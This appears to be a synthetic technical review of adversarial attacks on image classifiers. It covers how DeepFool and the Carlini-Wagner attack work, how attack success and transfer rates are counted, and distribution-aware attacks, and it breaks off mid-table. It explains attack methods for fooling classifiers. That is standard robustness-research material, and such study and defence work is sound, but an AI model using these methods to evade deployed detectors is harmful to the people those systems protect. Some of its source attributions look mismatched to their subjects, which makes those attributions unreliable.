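# DeepFool, Carlini-Wagner and distribution-aware adversarial attacks: success rates and transfer compared

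## Adversarial examples and how an attack's success is counted

An adversarial example is an input that someone has slightly and deliberately altered so that a classifier mislabels it. The altered input usually looks unchanged to a person. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues, 2019) describes a well-known case in which an image classifier labels a photograph of a panda correctly, but labels it a gibbon with high confidence once faint noise is added. Researchers have studied this weakness in deep neural networks since about 2013 and have published many algorithms, called attacks, for producing such inputs.

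Two long-established attacks, DeepFool and the Carlini-Wagner attack, look for the smallest change to an input that makes the model assign it a different label. Distribution-aware attacks also use information about which inputs are common or plausible in the data. The two groups are hard to compare because researchers count success in several ways, which give different results.

### Logits, margins and the decision boundary

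For an image classifier, an input x is a long list of pixel values, usually on a scale from 0 to 1. The classifier f computes one raw score per class from it, and each such score is a logit. The label is the class with the highest logit. Suppose a network gives a photograph of a cat the logits 4.1 for cat, 3.6 for dog and 0.2 for fox. The logit margin is the true class's logit minus the highest other logit:

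m(x) = f_y(x) − max f_c(x), over all classes c other than the true class y.

Here the margin is 0.5, which is positive, so the label is correct. If a small change to the pixels moves the cat and dog logits to 3.7 and 3.9, the margin falls to −0.2 and the label becomes "dog". Somewhere between the two images, the two highest logits are equal. The decision boundary is the set of all such inputs, and an attack is a search for a small change that moves an image across it.

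Two norms are standard for measuring the length of a perturbation. The L2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, and the L-infinity norm is the largest change to any single pixel. If each pixel in a four-pixel image changes by 0.1, the L2 norm is √(4 × 0.01) = 0.2 and the L-infinity norm is 0.1. If one pixel changes by 0.2 and the rest stay the same, the L2 norm is still 0.2 but the L-infinity norm doubles. The two norms can differ much more on real images. A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 values, and changing every value by 16/255 gives an L-infinity norm of about 0.063 and an L2 norm of roughly 24. A perturbation size can therefore be interpreted only if its norm is given.

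In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), Carlini, Athalye and colleagues count x′ as an adversarial example if it is within some small distance ε of a natural input x and the classifier gets it wrong. The distance limit relies on the assumption that a small change does not alter what the image shows. This assumption fails at large ε. With an L-infinity budget of 0.5, an attacker can turn any image into a uniform grey square, and no classifier can do better than guess. Carlini and colleagues also concede that norm limits match real threats poorly. A malware author, for example, does not care how many bytes change as long as the program still does its damage and gets past the detector. They defend the norms by arguing that a model that fails under these limits will almost certainly fail under more realistic ones.

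### What the attacker wants and knows

A threat model specifies the attacker's goal, knowledge and permitted changes. An untargeted attack succeeds if the model outputs any wrong label, while a targeted attack succeeds only if the model outputs a label the attacker chose beforehand. The untargeted task is in principle always easier, but Carlini and colleagues note that running a targeted attack toward each wrong class in turn sometimes gives better results than a single untargeted run.

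An attacker with white-box access has the whole model, including its parameters and gradients (the derivatives that show how the output changes with each pixel). Black-box access provides less information, and the amount varies. Score-based attacks use the logits or probabilities that the model returns, while decision-based attacks use only the output label. Transfer-based attacks don't need to query the model, because the attacker prepares the examples on a different one.

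Brendel, Rauber and Bethge (2017), in *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, use "decision-based" for attacks that rely only on the model's final decision, and they class DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner as gradient-based. The name causes confusion because DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner also aim to cross the decision boundary. The paper's Boundary Attack, in its untargeted form, starts from random noise that the model already mislabels. It then moves towards the original image by taking random steps along the boundary, keeping a step only if the label stays wrong. Carlini and colleagues also call such methods "hard-label" attacks, which is a less confusing term.

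### Smallest change or fixed budget

DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner are minimum-norm attacks. They try to solve

minimise ‖δ‖ subject to: the label of x + δ is not y,

where δ is the perturbation. The problem has no closed-form solution for a deep network, so each attack returns a distance that is an upper bound on the true minimum, as Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) explain in *Adversarial Frontiers*. Success proves that an adversarial example exists at that distance. Failure may only mean that the attack was weak.

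A fixed-budget attack turns the problem round: it takes ε as given and raises the classifier's loss (its error on the true label) as far as it can within that limit. The common baseline is projected gradient descent, or PGD, which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) studied in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*. In its L-infinity form PGD starts at a random point within ε of the image, moves every pixel by a small step α in the direction that raises the loss, clips the result back into the permitted range, and repeats:

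x(t+1) = Π[ x(t) + α · sign(∇L(x(t), y)) ],

where Π is the clipping. Mądry and colleagues restarted it 100,000 times on individual images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. From this they conjectured that no other attack using only gradients would find much better examples.

Adversarial training uses the same procedure as a defence. At each training step, PGD alters the images and the network learns to give them their true labels. This reduces accuracy on unaltered images somewhat but makes the network more resistant to attacks within the budget used in training. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images in ten classes, Mądry and colleagues' 2017 network labelled 87.3% of clean test images correctly and 45.8% under 20-step PGD with a budget of 8 on the 0–255 pixel scale. Robustness is now usually tested with more than PGD alone. RobustBench, the public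 ranking of robust models, uses AutoAttack, a fixed sequence of four attacks.

### Transfer, and what to divide by

An adversarial example transfers when it is made on one model, the surrogate, and also fools another, the target. High success on the surrogate is a poor predictor of success on the target. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, made examples on ResNet-50, a convolutional network, with an L-infinity budget of 16/255. I-FGSM, which is nearly the same as PGD without the random start, fooled ResNet-50 on 99.6% of images. The same examples fooled VGG-16, another convolutional network, 36.5% of the time, and ViT, a vision transformer, 7.5% of the time. At the same budget, a later gradient method, GRA, fooled ResNet-50 slightly less often (97.5%) but ViT far more often (46.3%).

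Targeted attacks transfer even less often than untargeted ones. In *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks* (2016), targeted images produced the chosen label on the model they were made for but seldom on another, even when the label only had to be among the other model's top five predictions. Methods have improved since, and Wang and colleagues run targeted attacks for 300 iterations and untargeted ones for 10. But *Evaluating Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet* (2021) notes that many studies still report only untargeted transfer, without checking which wrong class the target model predicted. A "transfer rate" therefore usually refers to untargeted attacks unless otherwise specified.

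The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of attacked inputs that end up with a wrong label, or with the chosen label in a targeted attack. The rate depends on which inputs are counted in the denominator, and Carlini and colleagues point out that papers differ even on whether the classifier must have labelled the original image correctly. In a transfer attack, this requirement could apply to the source model, the target model or both, and the choice can change the result considerably.

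In an invented example, an experimenter attacks 1,000 images. Before the attack, both models classify 700 of them correctly, the target misclassifies 250, and only the surrogate misclassifies the other 50. Among the 700, the attack fools the surrogate on 500 images. It fools the target on 150 of those 500 and on none of the other 200. After the attack, the target still misclassifies the 250 and still classifies the 50 correctly.

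| What goes into the denominator | Count | Transfer rate |
|---|---|---|
| All images, with every wrong label from the target counted as a success | 400 of 1,000 | 40% |
| Images that the target first labelled correctly | 150 of 750 | 20% |
| Images that both models first labelled correctly | 150 of 700 | 21% |
| Images that both first labelled correctly and that fool the surrogate | 150 of 500 | 30% |
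| All images, with only the 150 that newly fool both models counted | 150 of 1,000 | 15% |

Versions of all these conventions appear in the literature. Wang and colleagues' formula divides by all adversarial examples. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2019) uses the number of inputs that the attacked classifier labelled correctly before the attack. *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* (2026) does the same for the target, to separate failures that the attack caused from errors the detector was already making. *A Survey on Transferability of Adversarial Examples Across Deep Neural Networks* (Gu, Jia and colleagues, 2023) describes the most popular measure as Q/P, where P is the number of examples that fool the surrogate and Q is the number of those that also fool the target. *Transferable Perturbations of Deep Feature Distributions* (2020) defines its transfer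 rates the same way.

Success rates are best calculated over images that both the surrogate and the target label correctly before the attack, as in the definition used by *Evaluating Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet*. If the target was already wrong, the unaltered image would also count as a successful transfer. If the surrogate was already wrong, a minimum-norm attack has nothing to do and can return the original image. Ignoring this rule can produce odd results. In Wang and colleagues' figures, I-FGSM scores 39.7% against an adversarially trained model but only 36.5% against the undefended VGG-16, probably because the defended model mislabels many of these images anyway and the formula counts those errors as successes.

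Whether a transferred example must also have fooled the surrogate is less settled. *Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning* (2025) argues for a conditional probability, the chance that an example fools the target given that it fooled the surrogate, because the joint probability also depends on both models' accuracy and the attack's strength on the surrogate. The conditional rate is the right one for measuring how well examples carry over, but an attack that fools the surrogate on 10 of 1,000 images and the target on 9 of those 10 would score 90% despite being of little use to an attacker. For DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner on undefended models, the two rates are nearly equal because both attacks almost always succeed on the surrogate. With a small fixed budget, the rates can differ widely.

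### Why perturbation sizes have to match

Even with the same denominator, two success rates are comparable only at the same perturbation size. Suppose that, in one direction from an image, the surrogate's boundary lies at an L2 distance of 0.5 and the target's at 0.8. A minimum-norm attack stops just past 0.5, so it fools the surrogate but not the target. A fixed-budget attack that moves the full ε = 1.0 in the same direction fools both. Over many such images, the transfer rates would be 0% and 100%, although both attacks found the same directions. Scaling the smaller perturbations to length 1.0 would remove the difference.

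This also happens outside toy cases. *Adversarial Examples* (2018), an early survey that tried several attacks on the same five networks, found that larger perturbations transferred more often. *Measuring the Transferability of Adversarial Examples* (Petrov and Hospedales, 2019) dealt with the problem by clipping the examples from three attacks, including Carlini-Wagner, in L-infinity before the final comparison. The Carlini-Wagner attack also has a confidence parameter, κ, which sets how far past the boundary (in logits) an example must go, so its transfer rate means little unless κ is also reported.

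White-box success rates have a similar defect. The 2018 survey gives DeepFool an untargeted success rate of 100% and Carlini-Wagner 98.4%, a difference too small to rank them by. An attack with no limit on distance should eventually reach 100%, so Carlini and colleagues recommend reporting the mean or median distance instead. Brendel and colleagues did so, using the median squared L2 distance per input value. On ResNet-50 it was 7.5 × 10⁻⁸ for DeepFool and 2.2 × 10⁻⁷ for Carlini-Wagner at its default settings, which makes the typical Carlini-Wagner perturbation about 1.7 times as long. But on the handwritten digits of MNIST, DeepFool's perturbations were about 1.4 times as long as Carlini-Wagner's.

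A robustness-perturbation curve gives a fuller picture than a success rate at a single ε, because it shows the share of inputs that the classifier still labels correctly under attack at every ε. A minimum-norm attack produces the whole curve in one run, since the examples only need to be sorted by distance, whereas a fixed-budget attack needs a new run or a search for each ε. The choice of ε strongly affects how defences rank. When Scionis and colleagues moved it away from RobustBench's reference value, nearly every defence changed rank, and 17 of them moved by at least five places on CIFAR-10 under the L2 norm. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) points out that the area under the curve depends on the model's clean accuracy, so models with different clean accuracies can't be compared directly by this area.

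### The label and the data distribution

All these measures use the classifier's output and the length of the perturbation. *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026), a study of medical imaging models, tested 3,500 combinations of dataset, budget, attack and model pair, and reported image-similarity scores alongside the success rates. Such a score compares an altered image with its original, but does not measure how likely the altered image would be to appear in the data.

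That gap matters because one explanation of adversarial examples, mentioned by Wiyatno and colleagues, is that they lie off the manifold of natural inputs, the thin region of pixel space that real images occupy. If so, a flipped label may record an error on an input unlike anything in the data, and the success rate counts it the same as an error on an ordinary input. This leaves open whether flipping one model's label is the right test of success, or whether the test should also consider where the altered input lies in the data distribution. For DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner, success means flipping the label. Distribution-aware attacks include the data distribution in the objective, the constraint or the success test, but whether this improves their results on the surrogate or on other models has to be tested by experiment.

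## How DeepFool and the Carlini-Wagner attack work

DeepFool and the Carlini-Wagner attack both search for a minimal perturbation that changes an image's predicted label. DeepFool estimates where the decision boundary lies, moves the image there, and repeats the process if the label has not changed. Carlini-Wagner uses a standard optimiser to minimise the sum of the perturbation's size and the logit margin. DeepFool typically needs a few dozen gradient computations per image, compared with tens of thousands for Carlini-Wagner.

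### DeepFool on a linear model

*DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) starts with a linear two-class model, which is simple enough to solve exactly. The model computes a score, f(x) = w·x + b, where w holds one weight per pixel, b is a constant, and w·x is the sum of each weight times its pixel. The sign of the score gives the label, so the decision boundary is the flat surface where f(x) = 0.

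A perturbation r changes the score by w·r, so it reaches the boundary when w·r = −f(x). Many perturbations satisfy this equation. The shortest one lies along w, because any movement at right angles to w adds length without changing the score. Substituting r = a·w and solving for a gives

r = −(f(x) / ‖w‖²) · w, which has length |f(x)| / ‖w‖.

For a two-pixel input with a score of 1 and w = (3, 4), ‖w‖ is 5. The shortest perturbation is −(1/25) · (3, 4) = (−0.12, −0.16), with a length of 0.2. It lowers the score by 3 × 0.12 + 4 × 0.16 = 1, exactly enough to reach the boundary.

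With more classes, the current class y has a separate boundary with each rival class k. The distance to that boundary depends on two quantities: the gap between the two logits, and how quickly the gap closes as the image changes. The second is the length of the difference between the two logits' gradients, w_k = ∇f_k(x) − ∇f_y(x). The distance is therefore

d_k = (f_y(x) − f_k(x)) / ‖w_k‖.

Suppose a model gives an image the logits 5 for cat, 3 for dog and 2 for fox. The gaps are 2 for dog and 3 for fox. If the gradient differences have lengths 1 and 4, the dog boundary is at distance 2/1 = 2 and the fox boundary at 3/4 = 0.75. The fox boundary is nearer even though dog has the second-highest logit, so DeepFool adds (3/16) · w_fox to the image. Since w_fox has length 4, this step has length 0.75, and it closes the gap of 3.

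The same reasoning works for other norms, with a different measure of the gradient. If no pixel may change by more than ε, a perturbation can change the score by at most ε times the sum of the absolute weights. The L-infinity distance is therefore the gap divided by that sum. For the weights (3, 4) and a score of 1, the distance is 1/7, or about 0.14, and both pixels change by that amount.

### The DeepFool loop

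A deep network is not linear, so the formula is only accurate near the point where the gradients were computed. DeepFool applies it repeatedly:

1. Compute the logits and their gradients at the current image.
2. Calculate the distance to each rival class's boundary as if the network were linear.
3. Move the image to the nearest of these estimated boundaries.
4. Stop if the label has changed. Otherwise, return to the first step.

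At the end, DeepFool multiplies the total perturbation by 1.02. This overshoot is needed because the steps can get ever closer to the boundary without crossing it.

A one-variable example shows why. Let f(x) = x² − 4. For positive inputs, the boundary is at x = 2. Starting from 5, the loop moves to 2.9, then 2.14, then 2.005. It never passes 2, but lengthening the total change of about −3 by 2% moves the input across the boundary to 1.94. From 1, the first step goes to 2.5. This flips the label, so DeepFool stops with a change of 1.5, although a change just over 1 would have been enough.

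In the two-class case this procedure is a form of Newton's method, a standard way to find where a function equals zero. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found that DeepFool usually fooled the classifier in fewer than three iterations. On a 2015 laptop, it took 0.11 seconds per image for a small MNIST network, compared with more than 4 seconds for an earlier attack that solved a series of optimisation problems. They also note that DeepFool is greedy, meaning it takes the best available step each time, so it may not find the smallest perturbation overall.

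Eight years later, *SuperDeepFool* (Abdollahpoorrostam, Abroshan and Moosavi-Dezfooli, 2023) measured how far DeepFool falls short of finding the smallest perturbation, which must end on the boundary and meet it at a right angle. The paper reports the cosine of the angle between DeepFool's perturbations and the perpendicular for three CIFAR-10 networks, where 1 is a perfect match. The cosine was 0.89 for LeNet, a small early network, but only 0.14 for ResNet-18 and 0.21 for a wide ResNet. So on modern networks, DeepFool often reaches the boundary quickly but in a direction far from the shortest one.

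### The Carlini-Wagner objective

Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, use an optimiser instead of a geometric formula. An optimiser cannot work with the label directly, because the label stays constant until it suddenly jumps and so has no useful gradient. They replace the requirement that the label must change with a penalty g that measures how far the image is from having the wanted label:

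minimise ‖δ‖² + c · g(x + δ), with every pixel of x + δ between 0 and 1.

The constant c sets the weight of the penalty relative to the squared length. In a targeted attack towards class t, the penalty is

g(x′) = max( max f_i(x′) − f_t(x′), −κ ), where the inner maximum covers all classes i other than t.

Rony, Hafemann and colleagues (2018), in *Decoupling Direction and Norm for Efficient Gradient-Based L2 Adversarial Attacks and Defenses*, give the untargeted version, which is simply max(m(x′), −κ). This is the logit margin m, with a lower limit of −κ. The confidence parameter κ therefore decides how negative the margin can become before the penalty stops falling:

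| Logit margin m(x′) | Label | Penalty at κ = 0 | Penalty at κ = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Correct | 3 | 3 |
| 1 | Correct | 1 | 1 |
| −1 | Wrong | 0 | −1 |
| −4 | Wrong | 0 | −4 |
| −6 | Wrong | 0 | −4 |

At κ = 0, the penalty stops falling as soon as the label flips. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) explains that the optimiser then only reduces the distance to the original image. If it shrinks the perturbation too much, the margin becomes positive again and the penalty pushes the image back across the decision boundary. The final image therefore lies very close to that boundary.

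At κ = 4, the penalty keeps falling past a margin of −1 until the wrong class leads by 4 logits. The model then gives the wrong class about 55 times (e⁴) the probability of the right one. This lead requires a larger perturbation. In the linear example, a targeted attack towards fox must change the gap by 3 + 4 = 7 instead of 3, so the perturbation grows from 0.75 to 1.75. Attackers accept the larger perturbation mainly because high-confidence examples transfer more often.

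The effect of a given κ depends on the scale of the network's logits. Multiplying all the logits by ten leaves every label unchanged, but a lead of 4 after the scaling corresponds to a lead of only 0.4 before it. Two experiments that use the same κ on different networks may therefore push their examples very different distances past the decision boundary.

The untargeted version also has a weakness that DeepFool avoids. It uses only the highest rival logit, which in the example belongs to dog. If the directions towards dog and fox are perpendicular, gradient descent from the original image moves towards the dog boundary at distance 2, even though the fox boundary is only 0.75 away. Running a separate targeted attack towards each class would find the nearer boundary. Carlini and Wagner therefore describe an untargeted attack as a substitute that takes less computation than running all the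 targeted ones but is often less accurate. Their evaluation concentrates on targeted attacks.

### Keeping pixels valid and choosing c

Pixel values have to stay between 0 and 1. Carlini-Wagner ensures this by optimising a new variable, u, in place of the pixels:

x′ = ½ (tanh(u) + 1).

The tanh function lies between −1 and 1, so x′ always lies between 0 and 1 and the optimiser can change u freely. For example, the pixel is 0.5 when u is 0 and about 0.98 when u is 2. Clipping the pixels after every step would also keep them valid, but it can disturb optimisers that carry momentum from one step to the next. Clipping inside the objective creates flat regions where the gradient is zero. In practice, the choice mattered little for the best penalties. With the logit penalty, Carlini and Wagner got nearly the same average distance when they clipped after each step as when they used tanh.

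The choice of c matters more. In the linear example, a targeted attack towards fox moves the image a distance s in the shortest direction to the boundary. Until the image reaches that boundary at s = 0.75, the objective is s² + c(3 − 4s), which has its minimum at s = 2c. With c = 0.1, the optimiser settles at s = 0.2, where the image is still classified as a cat. It reaches the boundary only when c is at least 0.375. For the dog boundary, at s = 2, the objective is s² + c(2 − s), which has its minimum at s = c/2, so c must be at least 4. Two boundaries of the same image can need values of c that differ by a factor of more than ten.

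A larger c than necessary does no harm in a linear model, but in a deep network it makes the early steps reduce the penalty as quickly as possible, regardless of the perturbation's length, so the optimiser can end at a more distant solution. On MNIST, Carlini and Wagner found that the attack rarely succeeded with c below 0.1 and always succeeded with c above 1, but with longer perturbations. For 70% of images, the smallest c that worked gave a distance within 5% of the best available value.

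The attack therefore looks for the smallest successful c by binary search. If 0.1 fails and 1 succeeds, the next run tries 0.55; if that succeeds too, the following run tries 0.325. Each run is a complete optimisation of up to 10,000 steps. No single value would suit every image. When Rony and colleagues recorded the best c for individual MNIST images, it ranged from 2⁻¹¹ to 2⁵, a factor of about 65,000.

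### Why the penalty uses logits

A classifier converts its logits into probabilities with the softmax function, which exponentiates each logit and divides it by the total. With two classes, a margin of m gives the correct class the probability

p = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵐ),

and the slope of p with respect to m is p(1 − p). At a margin of 2, p is 0.88 and the slope is about 0.1. At a margin of 10, p is 0.99995 and the slope is about 0.00005. At a margin of 120, the slope is smaller than any positive number in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, so the computer records zero. An attack that follows the probability then has no direction to move in, although the image may be close to the boundary. The margin itself has a slope of 1 at all three points, and what remains is the gradient of the logits, which doesn't shrink merely because the model is confident.

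Even a small but non-zero gradient causes trouble because it changes so much during the search. With a cross-entropy penalty (the usual training loss, which takes the logarithm of a class's probability), Carlini and Wagner measured an average gradient of about one-millionth near the original image and about one-half at the closest adversarial example. A value of c large enough to start the search is far too large by the end. By contrast, the target class's logit rose almost linearly along a straight line from an image to its adversarial version, with a correlation above 0.9, so one value of c can work for the whole search.

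Carlini and Wagner compared seven penalties on MNIST with random target classes. With the tanh variable, both logit penalties always succeeded. Three penalties that used probabilities without a logarithm succeeded only 44% to 55% of the time. Cross-entropy always succeeded but needed perturbations about 25% longer than the best logit penalty. Another penalty that took the logarithm of the target's probability did almost as well as the logit penalties, perhaps because the logarithm largely undoes the exponential in the softmax. The evidence is therefore strongest against raw probabilities and does not rule out every penalty computed from them.

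DeepFool can run into the same problem if it uses softmax outputs. If it uses logits, their scale doesn't matter, because multiplying them by ten multiplies both the gap and the gradient by ten and leaves the distance the same. Defensive distillation, which inflates the logits during training, stopped several early attacks by making the softmax gradients vanish.

### What the two attacks return

DeepFool stops at the first image with a different label. Carlini-Wagner continues after the label flips, tries other values of c, and returns the closest successful image, so it needs far more computation. Rony and colleagues attacked 1,000 images from each dataset and recorded an average of 25 gradient computations for DeepFool on CIFAR-10 and 36,009 for Carlini-Wagner. On ImageNet, the averages were 41 and 21,309, and the full Carlini-Wagner run took more than 35 hours on one graphics card. Carlini-Wagner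 is practical for an attacker who needs a single image but too slow for adversarial training, which needs new examples at every training step.

The extra computation does not guarantee shorter perturbations. On the Inception v3 network, Carlini and Wagner reported DeepFool perturbations almost three times as long as their own. Rony and colleagues tested the same architecture with different implementations and found that DeepFool's successful perturbations were about a fifth shorter on average than those of the Carlini-Wagner attack. The reported distance therefore depends on the settings and code as well as the algorithm.

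The two attacks' results also lie at different distances past the boundary. When Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues shortened DeepFool's perturbations on a CIFAR-10 network, the success rate fell sharply only at about 90% of the original length, so the excess was more than DeepFool's 2% overshoot. Carlini-Wagner at κ = 0 ends so close to the boundary that rounding pixel values to whole numbers from 0 to 255, as they are stored in image files, can move the example back to the correct side. When this happens, Carlini and Wagner's code adjusts one pixel value at a time until the attack works again. At κ = 4, the example lies well past the boundary by design, so rounding is much less likely to undo the attack.

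### Later minimum-norm attacks

Later attacks tried to combine DeepFool's speed with Carlini-Wagner's thoroughness. Rony and colleagues' DDN (Decoupled Direction and Norm) removes the constant c and controls the perturbation's length, ε, separately from its direction. Each step moves in the direction that raises the cross-entropy loss, then rescales the perturbation to length ε. If the image is adversarial, ε falls by 5%; otherwise, it rises by 5%. The perturbation therefore shrinks and grows around the boundary while its direction improves. Running 100 steps on 1,000 ImageNet images took less than 10 minutes.

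DeepFool's steps also have nothing to keep them near the original image, since each one starts from wherever the last one ended. Croce and Hein (2019), in *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack*, correct this with an attack called FAB. It makes the same linear estimate of the boundary but projects two points onto it, the current image and the original, and moves to a weighted average of the two projections:

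x(i+1) = (1 − α) · P(x(i)) + α · P(x_original),

where P is the projection onto the estimated boundary and α sets the pull towards the original. FAB also adds a small overshoot. When the label flips, FAB moves the image 10% of the way back to the original and carries on searching, where DeepFool would have stopped. In a test on an adversarially trained MNIST model, the weighted average alone already improved on DeepFool.

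*Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints* (Pintor, 2021) introduced FMN, which is closer to DDN. FMN looks for the most confident misclassification within a radius ε while adjusting ε towards the boundary. It extends this idea to several norms, including L-infinity and the number of changed pixels. *HO-FMN* (2024), which tunes FMN's settings automatically, describes the attack as alternating between two steps. One reduces ε while the image is adversarial, and the other moves the perturbation towards the adversarial region within that limit. The search starts with no limit so that the first steps can explore freely.

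SuperDeepFool corrects the poor direction of DeepFool's perturbation. It runs DeepFool until the label flips, finds the perpendicular to the boundary at that point, and keeps only the part of the perturbation that lies along it. For example, if DeepFool returns (0.6, 0.8), with length 1, and the perpendicular is (1, 0), the projection keeps (0.6, 0), with length 0.6. If the boundary is flat, this is the shortest perturbation. If it is curved and the shortened perturbation no longer flips the label, DeepFool starts again from the new point. On CIFAR-10, SuperDeepFool reduced the median perturbation length from 0.15 to 0.10 and raised the average number of gradient computations from 14 to 32. It is the simplest of the improvements to DeepFool, and its results suggest that much of the original attack's excess length came from direction and could be removed with little extra computation.

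### The margin inside AutoAttack

The logit margin also became part of AutoAttack, the test behind the RobustBench ranking. *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020) combines two versions of PGD that set their own step sizes with FAB and Square Attack, a black-box method that makes up to 5,000 queries. One version of PGD raises the cross-entropy loss. The other raises a loss called the Difference of Logits Ratio, or DLR, which *New Adversarial Image Detection Based on Sentiment Analysis* (2023) writes, in its untargeted form, as

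DLR(x, y) = −m(x) / (largest logit − third-largest logit).

The numerator is the margin that Carlini-Wagner uses. *Attacking Adversarial Attacks as A Defense* (2021) explains that the denominator counters changes in the scale of the logits. With logits of 4.1 for cat, 3.6 for dog and 0.2 for fox, the DLR for a cat image is −0.5/3.9, or about −0.13. Logits ten times as large would give the same result. If the perturbation changes the cat and dog logits to 3.7 and 3.9, the margin is −0.2 and the DLR becomes 0.2/3.7, or about 0.05. A positive value means that the network misclassifies the image. AutoAttack uses a targeted version of this loss against nine classes.

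Unlike Carlini-Wagner with a positive κ, AutoAttack requires no particular depth past the boundary. An image counts as broken if any of the four attacks finds a version within distance ε whose margin is negative:

‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε and m(x′) < 0.

Earlier PGD evaluations had used the same condition. AutoAttack added a fixed set of attacks and settings, so that researchers would test different defences with similar force. *Phase-shifted Adversarial Training* (2023), for example, takes its AutoAttack settings from RobustBench's standard version and describes AutoAttack as typically one of the strongest attacks. FAB, a minimum-norm attack, still looks for the shortest perturbation, but AutoAttack records only whether that perturbation fits within ε. An example that crosses the boundary at 1.01ε counts as a failed attack, and one at 0.1ε counts the same as one at 0.99ε.

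## Theory of why attacks transfer and what the input distribution adds

DeepFool and the Carlini-Wagner attack at κ = 0 stop just past the surrogate's decision boundary, so their examples transfer only if the target's boundary is no further away in the same direction. An attacker who cannot see the target can make transfer more likely by going further past the surrogate's boundary, or by choosing a direction in which different models have similar boundaries. The input distribution may help the attacker choose that direction, because models trained for the same task learn from similar data.

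### Three uses of the input distribution

Let p(x) be the density of inputs, which measures how likely the data source is to produce something like x, and let p(x | y) be the density within class y. An attack can use a density to choose the direction of the perturbation or to restrict which altered inputs are allowed. It can also treat the whole dataset as one distribution and shift it within a single perturbation budget shared by all inputs.

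A class-distribution attack follows the density of a class. Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Understanding and Boosting Adversarial Transferability from a Distribution Perspective*, describe an untargeted attack whose steps make an image less typical of its own class y:

x(t+1) = x(t) − α · ∇ log p(x(t) | y),

where α is the step size. The targeted version makes the image more typical of a chosen class c:

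x(t+1) = x(t) + α · ∇ log p(x(t) | c).

An ordinary gradient attack follows ∇ log p(y | x) instead, the gradient of the classifier's probability for a label. Bayes' rule gives the relation between the two:

∇ log p(y | x) = ∇ log p(x | y) − ∇ log p(x).

The directions therefore differ even for a perfect classifier. The last term removes any change that raises or lowers the image's plausibility equally under every class. The true densities for photographs are unknown, so Zhu and colleagues fine-tune the surrogate to make its gradient approximate that of the class density.

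An in-distribution attack uses the density as a constraint:

maximise L(x + δ, y) subject to: ‖δ‖ ≤ ε and p(x + δ) ≥ τ,

where L is the classifier's loss and τ is the lowest acceptable density. In practice, an estimate of the data manifold replaces the density condition. *Understanding Adversarial Robustness Against On-manifold Adversarial Examples* (2022) describes two such estimates. One comes from a generative model, which turns a short list of numbers into an image, and the attack alters those numbers instead of the pixels. The other restricts δ to the directions in which the training images vary most. This second method keeps the norm limit, so every perturbation it permits is also open to an ordinary attack with the same ε. If both searches were exact, the in-distribution attack could never succeed more often on the surrogate. Any advantage has to come from transfer, from plausibility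 or from evading a detector.

A distributional attack changes what the budget applies to. An ordinary attack gives each input its own budget, and *Fundamental Tradeoffs in Distributionally Adversarial Training* (2021) writes the damage as the average, over the data, of the largest loss within distance ε of each input. A distributional attack solves

maximise E_Q[L(x′, y)] subject to: W(Q, P) ≤ ε,

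where P is the data distribution, Q is the altered distribution, E_Q is the average over Q, and W is the Wasserstein distance. This distance is the smallest average distance by which one would have to move the probability in P to turn it into Q. Suppose one image lies 0.1 from the boundary and another 0.5. With ε = 0.3 per image, an ordinary attack flips only the first label. With an average budget of 0.3, the attacker can spend 0.1 on the first image and 0.5 on the second and flip both.

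If the limit applies to the largest perturbation instead of the average, the distributional problem becomes the ordinary one. This is why PGD and its one-step version, FGSM, are special cases of the attack in *Wasserstein distributional robustness of neural networks* (Bai, Jiang and He, 2023). Minimum-norm and distributional attacks can also be combined. The method in *Wasserstein Robust Classification Error* (2025) can take candidate images from Carlini-Wagner, DDN, FAB or FMN and then divide the budget among them. *Distributional Adversarial Attacks and Training in Deep Hedging* (2025) applies the same distributional objective to neural networks in finance.

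The Wasserstein limit does not keep individual images plausible. If an attack moves every image by 0.2 along a direction in which natural images hardly vary, the Wasserstein distance is at most 0.2, but every altered image may look unlike the data.

Some attacks with a similar name learn a distribution q over perturbations δ, chosen to maximise the average of L(x + δ, y) when δ is drawn from q. This distribution describes the attacker's noise and contains no information about which inputs are common. Zhu and colleagues make the same distinction between their method and generators that learn perturbations.

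### An example with two features

A small invented problem shows how these attacks differ. There are two equally common classes, positive and negative. Feature 1 has mean +2 in the positive class and −2 in the negative class, with a standard deviation of 1. Feature 2 has mean 0 and standard deviation 0.05 in both classes, so it says nothing about the class. The surrogate f and the target h are

f = x1 + 10 · x2 and h = x1 + 5 · x2,

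and each predicts the positive class when its score is above zero. The score is the positive class's logit minus the negative class's, so for a positive input it equals the logit margin.

The surrogate and target are both good classifiers. They mislabel about 3.7% and about 2.6% of natural inputs, compared with 2.3% for the best possible classifier, which ignores feature 2. Their weight on feature 2 reduces accuracy only slightly because the feature hardly varies, but it lets an attacker reach the decision boundary with a small change to the input.

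The table shows several points where an attack might move a positive input that starts at (2, 0). The last column is the probability that the positive class is still correct, 1 / (1 + e^(−4·x1)), which depends only on feature 1.

| Input | Distance moved | Surrogate score f | Target score h | Feature 2, in standard deviations from its mean | Chance that "positive" is correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
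| (2, 0) | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 99.97% |
| (1.98, −0.198) | 0.20 | 0 | 0.99 | 4.0 | 99.96% |
| (1.96, −0.396) | 0.40 | −2 | −0.02 | 7.9 | 99.96% |
| (1, −0.1) | 1.0 | 0 | 0.5 | 2 | 98% |
| (0.5, −0.1) | 1.5 | −0.5 | 0 | 2 | 88% |
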